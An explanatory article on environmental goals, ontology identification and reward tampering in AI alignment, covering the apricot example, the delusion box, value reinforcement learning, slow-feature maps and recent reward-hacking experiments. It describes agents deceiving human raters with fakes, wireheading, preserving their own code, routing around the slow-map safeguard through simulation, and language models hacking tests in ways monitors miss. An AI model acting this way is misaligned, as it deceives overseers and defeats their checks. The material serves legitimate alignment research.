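# Environmental goals, ontology identification and reward tampering

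## Goals about the world and goals about sensor readings

In AI alignment, an environmental goal is about the state of the world outside an AI system, and a sensory goal is about what the system perceives. Designers nearly always want something to be true of the world, but a system receives only sensor readings, and most training methods work on those readings. The problem of environmental goals is how to build a system that pursues the intended state of the world even when it could produce the same readings more easily in some other way. This problem leads to two others. Ontology identification is the problem of locating the intended object of a goal in a system's internal model of the world, which may use terms that no human chose and may change as the system learns. Reward tampering is a system's improper influence on the process that scores its behaviour.

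In the theory of agents, an agent receives inputs, called percepts, and outputs actions that affect its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward, a number that it receives as a percept alongside others such as camera images. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Many agents also have a world-model, an internal model of their surroundings that predicts the results of actions. World-models usually contain latent variables, which are quantities that no sensor reports directly and that the agent has to infer from its percepts. For example, a camera reports the pixels that show a box, but the agent has to infer the position of a cup behind it.

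### The apricot on the plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem in *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website where he explained much of his alignment work in the mid-2010s. In his example, the designers want one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera. A human watches the plate and presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on it, which sends the agent a reward of 1 instead of 0. This works as long as the agent can do little. The reward arrives exactly when there is an apricot on the plate, so an agent that learns to obtain the reward also learns to supply the apricot.

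Suppose the agent can make a convincing wax apricot with less effort than it takes to fetch a real one. The human sees the fake, believes it is real and presses the button. The apparatus works correctly, and only her belief is false. An agent that can reach the button can skip the fake and press the button itself, so the human's opinion no longer matters. It could also change how the button's signal is received, for example by rewiring the circuit so that an unpressed button registers as pressed. Finally, the agent can take over the reward channel, the input where the number arrives, and write a 1 there at every moment. The reward then no longer depends on the room, the human or the button.

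Yudkowsky treats all four failures as one problem because they occur along the same causal chain, which runs from apricot to eye, finger, button, wire and reward. The designers care about the apricot, but the agent's training depends on the reward at the end. In each failure, the agent intervenes somewhere in between and produces every later step without the apricot. Later work sorts such interventions into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information it receives. Locking the button away blocks one of these interventions, but the mismatch between the percept and the intended result remains.

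Training may not reveal that mismatch. Yudkowsky makes this precise with a toy problem, which nobody had run when he wrote. Latent variables $E_1, \dots, E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1 = 1$ means that there is an apricot on the plate. During training the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by clipping every number in its output to the range from 0 to 0.5. Under this restriction the agent can affect only the first $m$ variables. The others stay at zero, and as long as they do, the reward $R$ equals $E_1$. Then the designers lift the restriction. The agent can now also get reward when $E_1 = 0$, and get it more easily, by setting the remaining variables to certain non-zero values. Yudkowsky expects an ordinary reinforcement learner to produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier source of reward in the second. To solve the problem, an agent would have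 to use the wider range of actions to bring about $E_1$ more effectively, so freezing its learning after the first phase does not count as a solution.

All of this concerns an agent that optimizes its reward percept. Researchers disagree about whether training on a reward signal produces such an agent.

### AIXI and the delusion box

A more intelligent agent would still have this mismatch, since even AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has it. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how AIXI works. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its percepts in response to its actions. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses count for more. When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every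 program that predicted something else. It then considers every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, uses the remaining programs to compute the expected reward of each sequence, and outputs the first action of the best one. No computer can run this procedure, and Hutter calls this the model's major drawback. AIXI is still useful as a limiting case because its failures can't be attributed to a lack of intelligence.

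A program influences AIXI's choice only through the percepts it predicts. Suppose one program simulates a room with a real apricot and another simulates a room with a wax one. If both predict the same percepts for the same actions, they give every plan the same expected reward, and AIXI has no preference between the two situations. A designer can make the agent maximize something other than reward, such as the number of orange pixels in the camera image, but that is still a function of its inputs. The formalism offers no way to refer to the apricot, because arbitrary programs have no common format for representing apricots. Soares concludes that Hutter's framework describes an agent that maximizes sensory rewards, which is different from achieving goals in the world. *a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes computing utility from the programs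 themselves instead of their outputs, but someone would then have to supply a rule that can score the internal workings of any program.

AIXI's formalism also places the agent outside its world. Percepts come in, actions go out, and nothing else crosses the boundary, so that, taken literally, there are no wires inside the agent for anyone to cut. Yudkowsky had argued informally that AIXI would nonetheless find ways to control its reward channel, as LessWrong's *Delusion Box* records. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, found a simple way to represent this. They split the environment in two. An inner environment behaves like the ordinary world and emits an observation $o^e_t$ at each step $t$. Between it and the agent sits a delusion box, which turns that observation into the one that the agent receives:

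$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

The agent supplies the program $d$ as part of its action $a_t$. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output anything.

Ring and Orseau then asked which of four variants of AIXI would use the box. For the reinforcement learner the answer follows from a short calculation. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth more than $P$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, since even without a box the agent cannot do better than 1. The agent therefore starts to use the box no later than when

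$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work brings half the maximum reward, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent does no better, because Ring and Orseau define its goal as a function of its observations. It programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success, provided that this is sufficiently shorter than achieving the goal without the box. An agent that gains utility by predicting its inputs programs the box to display a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are arguments, not theorems, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to find the box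 credible. The knowledge-seeking agent also doesn't solve the apricot problem, since it has no particular reason to put the apricot on a plate.

The deluded agent can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's own program, and argued, for a simplified case, that the optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code. It already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something changes its code. It can overwrite only the reward part of its observations and use the rest to detect threats.

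In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds to the delusion box by proposing to compute the utility function on the agent's model of the environment, so that a false observation has no value in itself. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard answers that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways anyway. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a designer would find the thing the goal is about in the agent's model.

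Wyeth and Hutter (2025) continued work on the idealized case in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They set out to formalize the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI when it is part of its own world, and to prove that they occur.

### Why more sensors postpone the failure

The obvious remedy, watching the plate more closely, sometimes works. In a 2016 comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano retold a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group had shown a robot a task, which Christiano remembered as putting a block into a slot, then trained it to recognize success and to reproduce what it recognized. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. Christiano believed that the group fixed the problem by adding data on the positions of the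 robot's joints, but he noted that the story does not illustrate the full difficulty.

Joint data could help because that robot presumably had no way to falsify them, but a more capable system might have one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) considers a system that learns to put food in a room, using data from a camera, a scale and a human with a button. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are will pass all three checks. If the designers add a fourth instrument, a better fake can pass that check too, and a capable enough agent can put a television screen in front of any camera. Adding a channel that only reports interference with the reward doesn't help either because, as Arbital points out, an agent whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with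 that channel too.

Adding sensors makes deception harder but doesn't change the agent's goal. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to do the task honestly. Taylor and colleagues concede that making a real sandwich is probably easier than creating a detailed virtual reality, but they expect deception to become relatively easier when the task is very difficult. They also consider a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system cannot come up with a particular strategy. An engineer working with one machine of known and fixed abilities doesn't have to accept that standard, but it is hard to avoid for systems whose abilities keep growing. For those systems, Taylor and colleagues want one that would give a low score to a plan to fool all the sensors at once, even if it found such a plan.

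The same reasoning limits what experiments can show. If a laboratory environment contains one percept that always matches the apricot and that no action can corrupt, an agent that has only learned to pursue the percept may appear to pursue apricots, so success there is not evidence of an environmental goal.

### Two neighbouring problems, and the setting of bounded tasks

A goal can be about the world and still be the wrong goal. Taylor and colleagues warn that if designers teach a system the concept "screwdriver" from examples, the simplest concept that fits may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The system then fills a box with real but useless objects. Its sensors report them accurately, so a perfect solution to the apricot problem would not have helped.

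A correct goal can also do damage when a system pursues it too hard. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system instructed to make only 1000 paperclips, which spends every resource it has on making sure that it has really made 1000 and that its sensors have no faults. This system tries to keep its sensors accurate, whereas a system with a sensory goal, as in the apricot case, gains by corrupting them. An environmental goal doesn't prevent this kind of excess, and may even motivate it.

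Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the order "just paint all cars pink" to separate the problem of conveying a goal from that of limiting how the system pursues it. The word "just" rules out plans such as painting everything in the world to be sure of getting every car, but the designer must first convey the goal. If the designer holds a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam, the system receives a field of pixels, and the intended goal could equally be more pink pixels or more pictures.

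Taylor and colleagues listed "generalizable environmental goals" among eight open problems and used the order "Ensure that this human gets lunch today" as their example. The example belongs to a strand of MIRI's work between 2014 and 2017 on AI for bounded tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes such a system as one that follows human orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The hope was that describing one task safely would be easier than describing everything that humans value. Even a task as small as providing lunch is about the state of the world, and Taylor and colleagues proposed to score that state by its closeness to a known goal state.

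## The 2016 problem and its proposed measure of closeness to a goal state

Scoring a state of the world by its closeness to a goal state requires a measure of closeness, and a carelessly chosen measure will score a good fake as highly as the real thing. Taylor and colleagues sketch a possible measure in section 2.4 of their agenda, on generalizable environmental goals. They present it as a direction for research, after explaining why more ordinary ways of teaching the goal fall short.

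### What the training data leave open

The system that has to put food in a room learns either from rewarded button presses or from human labels that mark the camera and scale readings of various objects as good or bad. Taylor and colleagues say that such data suggest the intended goal but do not specify it precisely.

The system might learn the goal that there is food in the room, or the goal that the camera, the scale and the human all register food. Every ordinary training example satisfies both goals or neither, so the labels don't distinguish between them. The designers could add some fakes, such as a plastic sandwich labelled "bad". This helps against plastic sandwiches, but only because the labeller knew that the sandwich was plastic. The labels can separate food from fakes only as well as she can, because if a fake also deceives her, she labels it "good", and the example becomes evidence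 against the intended goal.

### Whether all reward hacking is the same failure

Taylor and colleagues also connect the problem to reward hacking, in which a system takes control of the physical mechanism that dispenses its reward and alters it. They suggest that all reward hacking can be seen as a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. The claim is plausible for reward hacking in this sense. A system whose goal is to have a sandwich in the room gains nothing by rewiring the reward dispenser, because that doesn't produce a sandwich.

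Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any case in which a system earns its reward in a way that nobody intended. The claim is weaker under this broader definition, and the agenda's own introduction contains a counterexample. A learner that plays video games for a reward equal to its score may find a glitch that produces very high scores, and then ignore the parts of the game that the programmers care about. The game reports the score correctly, and the learner has not tampered with the reward mechanism. This is specification gaming, in which a system earns unintended reward from a flawed reward function while the reward process works as built. A high score was already a goal about the state of the game, but it was the wrong goal, as in the example of the tiny screwdrivers.

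One could defend the claim by counting any goal other than the one the designers wanted as not "suitable", but the claim would then cover nearly every design failure and have little to do with sensors. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) list misspecified reward functions, delusion boxes and wireheading (in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal) as distinct reasons why people consider reinforcement learning unsafe. An environmental goal removes the motive for wireheading, but someone still has to choose the right goal.

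### Utility functions that an agent has to learn

According to Taylor and colleagues, designers have to supply three things for an agent to learn a goal about the world. The first is a type of world-state, the format in which the agent describes the world, so that a utility function has something to apply to. The second is a prior over utility functions, which assigns a plausibility to each possible goal before any evidence arrives. The third is a value-learning model, which relates utility functions to state changes and observations and so determines what counts as evidence for which goal. In the sandwich case, the world-state might be a list of objects and their positions, the prior would set the relative plausibility of "food in the room" and "food on camera", and the value-learning model would determine what the agent may conclude from a button press. Given all three, an ideal agent that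 maximizes expected utility is straightforward to define. Taylor and colleagues consider this a good general framework but think specifying its three parts will take significant research.

The framework comes from two attempts to extend AIXI. One is the model-based approach of Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The other is by Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, whose observation-utility maximizer replaces the reward with a utility function $U$ that scores an entire interaction history, the record of everything the agent has done and observed. After a history $h_{<k}$, it chooses

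$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,U(h).$$

Here $h$ ranges over complete histories up to a fixed horizon, and $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to each history if it takes action $a$ now. Because $U$ depends on actions as well as observations, it can give a low score to a history in which a sandwich appears on camera just after the agent has set up a screen in front of the camera. But whoever writes $U$ has to anticipate the screen.

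Dewey's value learner doesn't need a finished $U$. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for weighing them:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

The first distribution, $P_1$, again predicts histories. The second, $P_2$, gives the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given everything in $h$. $P_2$ serves as the value-learning model, and the designer has to supply it.

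*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post that explains Dewey's agent, gives the example of a drone that must bring someone a sandwich and can fly to either her home or her workplace. Suppose the drone considers both places equally likely to be where she wants the sandwich, and a correct delivery is worth 1. If the drone flies off at once, its expected value is 0.5. If it can first check a calendar that would make it 90 per cent sure of one place or the other, its expected value is 0.9. The drone has a reason to check because the formula weights each future history by the beliefs the drone would hold at the end of it, and so includes this gain in advance.

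This feature is also a weakness, since the drone can influence the history from which it will learn. If it is easier to fly to her home, the drone might gain by writing "at home" in the calendar. A good $P_2$ would give no weight to an entry the drone wrote itself, but then the designer has to foresee every way of forging evidence, much like having to foresee every fake sandwich.

### Reward as evidence

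*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a way around this, at least in a simple setting. Its agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. If the agent receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate utility function that does not assign the value $r$ to $s$.

With this rule alone, the agent still ranks its actions exactly as a reinforcement learner would. After a reward of 1, all the remaining candidates assign the current state a utility of 1, however the reward came about, so the agent's expected utility always equals its expected reward.

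A chess example shows how this goes wrong when an agent can arrange its evidence to point to a goal that is easier to satisfy. The agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and it can also set its reward sensor to report anything. It considers two utility functions. Both give the neutral position 0, but the true one, $u_1$, gives the loss −1, while the other, $u_2$, gives it +1. The agent correctly considers $u_1$ more likely, with a probability of 2/3. Yet its best plan is to lose on purpose with the sensor fixed at 1, because the reward of 1 will rule out $u_1$, and $u_2$ gives the loss the maximum score.

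To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict what the agent may do. For every state, the agent has a prediction $P(r \mid s)$ of the reward it will observe. Its beliefs about utility functions, $Q(u)$, imply a second distribution. $Q(r \mid s)$ is the total weight of the candidates that assign the value $r$ to $s$, so it describes the reward that the state deserves as far as the agent knows. The agent may take an action only if the two distributions agree in every state that the action could lead to:

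$$P(r \mid s) = Q(r \mid s).$$

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test because the agent is certain that it will observe a 1, but assigns only a one-third probability to the claim that a loss should produce a 1.

Under this restriction the reward drops out of the agent's calculations. The agent expects each candidate, after the reward arrives, to have an average probability of

$$\sum_r P(r \mid s)\,Q(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\,\frac{Q(u)\,Q(r \mid s, u)}{Q(r \mid s)} = Q(u).$$

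The first step is Bayes' theorem. In the second, $P(r \mid s)$ cancels against $Q(r \mid s)$, and what remains sums to $Q(u)$. So the agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in any particular direction as a result of its own choice, although the actual reward can still teach it something. In the same way, a decision to open the fridge is no evidence that there is milk inside, whereas seeing milk is. The value of an action then becomes

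$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} P(s \mid a)\,Q(u)\,u(s),$$

in which only states and their utilities appear. In the chess example the neutral position is worth 0 and a loss is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent no longer wants to lose.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, inverted, fixed at the lowest reward of −3, or fixed at the highest reward of 3. A reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The restricted agent calculated its $Q$ over ten candidate utility functions from its predicted rewards in two states where the sensor was known to be accurate. Under most settings, the actions it could then take led only to states with an accurate sensor. This confirms that the calculation works when there are few states and someone can identify some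 where the sensor is accurate, but it is little evidence that it would work in a system with a complicated world-model.

The theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave the extension to a sequence of actions as an open question. Some corrupted sensors also pass the test. In the neutral position, for instance, a sensor stuck at 0 reports the same reward as an uncorrupted one. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent has no incentive to corrupt its sensor in such cases and is unlikely to do it by accident.

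Of the three requirements, this work eases the need for a value-learning model, as Taylor and colleagues note, but leaves the type of world-state and the prior to the designer. The sandwich example shows why the prior matters. The human in Everitt and Hutter's model observes the state directly and without error, so the model has to treat a paper sandwich that deceives her as a case of corrupted reward. Suppose the agent is sure the paper sandwich would earn it a 1. If $Q$ is split evenly between "food in the room" and "looks like food to the human", only half of the weight is on a goal that gives the paper sandwich a 1, so the agent isn't allowed to make it. If all of the weight is on the second goal, the two distributions agree and the agent is allowed to make it. Honest training examples can't correct this, because both goals assign the same rewards in all of them.

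### A map in which real sandwiches are close together

The proposal by Taylor and colleagues builds one utility function from a single example, rather than using a prior over all possible goals. It assumes that the system has already learned a world-model that represents the world at any moment as a state $S$. $S$ has very many dimensions, so the right utility function may not be a simple function of it.

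The designers first need a goal state $G$ in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room. A human can put one there while the system watches, and $G$ is then whatever state the system thinks the world is in. They can't simply tell the system to restore $G$ in full, since $G$ also includes the time of day and every crumb on the floor. They need a map $\varphi$ that reduces each state to a short list of $n$ numbers, and the utility of a state is then its distance from the goal on this map, with a minus sign:

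$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert.$$

The maximum utility is 0, which a state has when the map sends it to $\varphi(G)$. Squaring the distance would not change the ranking of states, but it would make the system more averse to gambles that could end far from the goal.

The proposal depends on the map $\varphi$. Taylor and colleagues compare two states. In state A, the system has just put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the human into pressing the button. The sensor readings are the same in both states. To be useful, $\varphi$ has to place A close to $G$ and B far from it.

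To find such a map, Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system choose $\varphi$ so that a simple function of $\varphi(S)$ predicts the observations that would follow from $S$ under various actions. For example, if the system moved the camera, the sandwich in state A would still look like a sandwich, but the picture in state B would turn out to be flat. The world-model can predict this difference even if nobody ever moves the camera. Since A and B lead to different predictions, $\varphi$ plausibly places them apart, and the system prefers the real sandwich.

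This improves on the labels because it can reject a fake that no human has thought of, if some possible action would expose it. There is some precedent for such maps. Taylor and colleagues mention a 2016 agent by Abel and colleagues that grouped states into a few clusters and explored by trying actions it had not yet tried in the current state's cluster. But that map only had to help the agent explore, whereas $\varphi$ has to define the system's goal.

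A map that is good for prediction may not be good for measuring closeness to a goal state. Lighting affects nearly everything a camera records, while a sandwich affects only a small part of the image. Suppose that switching off the lights moves $\varphi$ by 8 and removing the sandwich moves it by 5. A lit room without a sandwich then has a utility of −5, and a dark room with a sandwich has at most −8, so the system prefers the lit room even though the human has no sandwich. Several examples of goal states under different lighting might fix this case, but someone would have to know which differences to vary.

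### The delusion box and the slow map

Taylor and colleagues then consider a state C that defeats this version of $\varphi$. The system unplugs the camera and the scale and plugs in a delusion box, programmed with a virtual room that responds to every action as the real room would in state A. Moving the camera won't reveal the deception, because the camera is no longer connected. All future observations from C match those from A, so a map built for predicting observations may give both states the same position.

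Their repair looks at the past. Let $C_{t-1}$ be the state just before the system enters the virtual room. At that point it can still turn back, look at the table and see that there is no sandwich on it. $C_{t-1}$ therefore leads to different predictions from A, and $\varphi$ plausibly places the two far apart. If $\varphi(C)$ lies close to $\varphi(A)$, it must lie far from $\varphi(C_{t-1})$. This follows from the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

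$$\lVert \varphi(C) - \varphi(C_{t-1}) \rVert \ge \lVert \varphi(C_{t-1}) - \varphi(A) \rVert - \lVert \varphi(C) - \varphi(A) \rVert.$$

So when the system enters the box, its position on the map jumps suddenly. Taylor and colleagues suggest that restricting $\varphi$ could rule out such jumps. The map would then consist of "slow" features, quantities that change little from one moment to the next, which they say had already proved useful in reinforcement learning.

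For example, suppose the map places "no sandwich" and "sandwich" 5 units apart, with A exactly at the goal. Without a restriction, the system can enter the box and move from 5 units away to 0 in one step, which gives the maximum utility. Now suppose $\varphi$ can change by at most 1 unit per step. Since $C_{t-1}$ is 5 units from A and C is at most 1 unit from $C_{t-1}$, C is at least 4 units from A. Its utility is at most −4, while the real sandwich's is 0, so the system prefers the real sandwich even though the box would deceive all of its sensors indefinitely.

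### Two objections to the limit on jumps

Taylor and colleagues say more work is needed to formalize and study the idea. The two objections below do not come from their paper or any other published source.

First, a limit on the size of each step doesn't limit where a sequence of steps can lead. After one step in the box, the system's position is at least 4 units from the goal, but after five steps it can be at the goal. The requirement to predict observations favours this outcome, because the system's future observations are the same as in state A throughout. If a real sandwich takes hundreds of steps to make, a five-step delay won't deter the system from using the box. A designer could penalize all movement on the map instead of capping it. The position might then stay where it was, since a feature that never changes is as slow as possible, but the result would depend on how the designer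 weighed slowness against simple predictions.

A more careful system wouldn't need to wait. It could program the box to simulate the room as it currently is, without a sandwich, and then enter the simulation. As long as the virtual room responds to every action as the real one would, entering it doesn't change the system's predictions about its observations, so its position on the map need not change. The system could then have a sandwich made inside the simulation at a realistic speed. Each simulated step leads to the same predictions as the corresponding real step, so the position moves by the same amount, and any limit that allows the real sandwich also allows the simulated one. This plan only requires the box to be able to imitate a room under arbitrary actions, which Taylor and colleagues already assume.

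The second objection is that honest work may involve the same jump. $C_{t-1}$ is supposed to be far from A because the system could still turn back and see an empty table, but so could a robot about to put a real sandwich on the table. By that reasoning, the state just before an honest delivery is also 5 units from the goal, and the limit leaves state A at least 4 units away, no better than state C. The goal state $G$ has the same problem, since it came about when a human put a sandwich down.

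A map could avoid this contradiction by spreading the delivery over several steps, so that the robot is 3 units from the goal at the door, 2 units away beside the table, and so on. A map built for prediction might do this without help, because a sandwich on its way to the table will usually be there soon. But a finished delusion box that is about to be plugged in will also soon make the camera show a sandwich, so it would earn the same partial credit.

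The limit could still be useful against a system that can only change its inputs suddenly, when real progress on the task is gradual. If a crop takes months to grow, a camera feed that suddenly shows a field of ripe wheat is suspicious. The two objections seem serious for a capable system with a good simulator. Both arise because a good enough simulation can reproduce $\varphi$ as long as $\varphi$ contains only what the system expects to observe.

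### Later work

No one appears to have tried to formalize the slow map or test it on a system with access to a delusion box. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about the same agenda, lists the difficulty of specifying goals about the real world among six potential problems with highly capable AI systems, but covers a different problem in technical detail. Taylor and colleagues republished the agenda as a book chapter in 2020. Meanwhile, research on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains agents to reach any state a user specifies, has produced learned maps in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. Such a map has a built-in limit on jumps, but its purpose is to reach goals efficiently, and it can keep A and C apart only if the states it takes as input already differ.

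Among later informal proposals, the forum post *Half-baked idea* suggests another method for learning environmental goals and asks readers to point out its biggest conceptual problems. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* addresses the 2016 problem more directly, although it does not discuss the map or the slow features. Demski considers a system that learns from examples to build bridges. If the system learns a classifier on its observations, it can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera, and the designers can't list every such trick in advance.

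His second design separates the model from the goal. The system learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and a classifier then learns from labelled examples which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. Demski objects that, because humans labelled the examples, the classifier could learn that "building a bridge" means "whatever was recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system". This hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and it is also about the physical world. More negative examples can't rule it out, because any example that the humans label as negative is negative under this hypothesis too. So the system may not reject a new trick for the reason one might expect, which is that the trick doesn't involve physically building a bridge.

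Demski suggests separating the two hypotheses by having humans also judge invented cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world with nobody to label anything. Only the intended hypothesis classifies it as a bridge. But humans can judge such a case only if the system can describe it in terms they understand, and the system's model may not use such terms.

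## Goals defined by the causes of sensory data

When Demski's bridge-builder learns from labelled states of its world-model, its goal is about whatever causes the camera image. Yudkowsky described the problem of teaching such a goal in April 2016, in Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. In his example, a teacher tries to teach an AI system the concept "strawberry" by showing strawberries and other objects to its webcam and labelling them. She means that whatever causes the image is a strawberry, but the system may learn the arrangement of pixels instead, as with the picture of the pink car. Yudkowsky proposes defining the goal in terms of causes. The system models how its percepts come about, and the labels identify something in that model.

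In a discussion attached to *identify goal concept*, Yudkowsky defines a concept as something that sorts states of the world, or of part of it, into positive and negative instances. A goal concept describes the set of worlds that an agent steers towards. Christiano objected that it is hard to tell which of these problems are real without at least a rough description of the whole system. Yudkowsky thought the problems had obvious formulations for agents with unlimited computing power, but conceded that a separable goal is harder to define in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. His toy problem partly addresses the objection because it specifies the environment and leaves only the agent unspecified.

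### The toy problem in full

At each time $t$, the latent variables $E_{1,t}, \dots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment and the agent takes an action $A_t$. It receives a complex percept $S_t$, which plays the part of the camera, and a simple percept $R_t$, the reward. Leaving chance aside, three functions connect them:

$$S_t = f(E_t), \qquad R_t = g(E_t, A_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = h(E_t, A_t).$$

The agent never observes $E$ directly. $R_t$ is guaranteed to equal $E_{1,t}$ only while the designers restrict the agent's actions. Once they lift the restrictions, the agent has easier ways to obtain reward.

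For example, suppose a robot arm works in rounds, each starting with an empty plate. In each round, it either tries to fetch an apricot or pushes the reward button, using a force between 0 and 1. Fetching succeeds with a probability of 0.8 times the force. The button has a stiff spring, so a force of 0.5 or less has no effect, while any greater force presses it 95 per cent of the time. $E_1$ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate, $E_2$ is 1 if the arm has pressed the button, and the reward is 1 if either of them is. During training, the designers cap the force at 0.5.

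| Policy | Reward per 100 rounds, restricted | Reward per 100 rounds, unrestricted | Apricots per 100 rounds, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch at half force | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fetch at full force | not available | 80 | 80 |
| Press the button | 0 | 95 | 0 |

During training, fetching yields 40 rewards and pressing yields none. Afterwards, pressing yields 95 and fetching yields 80. An agent that stops learning when training ends will keep delivering 40 apricots. An agent that solved the problem would use the extra force to fetch and deliver 80, even though pressing would yield 15 more rewards.

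An agent that delivers 80 apricots may still be pursuing an accurate camera image, so Arbital adds the condition that $A_t$ must be able to interfere with $S_{t+1}$ at some point in training. Suppose the arm can put a screen in front of the lens, which makes an apricot appear on camera in 99 rounds out of 100. An agent with a goal about the camera will switch to the screen and leave the plate empty, while an agent with a goal about $E_1$ will keep fetching apricots. The same condition must hold for every other percept.

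### Identifying the cause or learning not to tamper

Yudkowsky considers two approaches to the toy problem. One, causal identification, assumes that the environment has the structure of a known kind of causal model, such as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences and a probability for each influence. Designers would need a method that singles out $E_1$ while the agent is not interfering with any signals, and the resulting agent would have to keep optimizing $E_1$ once it can interfere.

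The alternative is to train an ordinary reinforcement learner not to tamper. The designers repeatedly widen its range of action, each time giving it an easier way to obtain $R$ without an apricot. At first a second signal, $Q$, marks each fake success. For the arm, $Q$ might mark pressing the button and later taping it down. The designers then switch $Q$ off and keep widening the range to test whether the arm leaves the button's wiring alone when it can first reach it.

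Yudkowsky thought this approach was much closer to something researchers could try with the software of the time, but he called it an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. The agent might learn to avoid only the interference it causes itself. He asked what would happen if somebody else interfered with the button. If a stranger tapes it down, the arm receives a reward of 1 in every round whatever it does. An agent that still pursues reward, and has merely learned to leave the button alone, then has no reason to fetch apricots, while an agent with a goal about $E_1$ still does. Yudkowsky nevertheless considered the approach worth trying, and allowed that in the most optimistic case an agent would learn to identify causes in order to avoid tampering.

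Experiments with language models have since produced something like the phase in which $Q$ is on. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can earn the proxy reward without the true one only by editing the test or solution file, so a simple file comparison catches every case. With a flat penalty for detected edits, hacking stayed below 20 per cent, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. This is good evidence that an accurate $Q$ can redirect learning while it is on.

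The monitor in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) detects only some of the hacks available to the model. When the researchers penalized the detected hacks or filtered them out of training, the model kept hacking, but almost exclusively in ways the monitor could not detect. It had learned to avoid detection, much as Yudkowsky feared, although his $Q$ is reliable while it is on. The researchers had more success with a method that concentrates the hacking behaviour in a separate component and removes that component before deployment. Before the removal, the model exploited trivial tests in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. Afterwards, hacking of all types fell to nearly zero. Yudkowsky's second phase would be a harder test, because the agent keeps getting new ways to cheat after the warnings have stopped.

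### Which link in the chain

Causal identification has its own difficulty, because every percept has a chain of causes. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the chain for a strawberry on a pedestal. The strawberry grows on a farm, one person puts it on the pedestal, and a second person sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses a button to label it as a positive example. Each of these events helps explain the label. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask why a perception is of an apple and not of the light the apple reflects.

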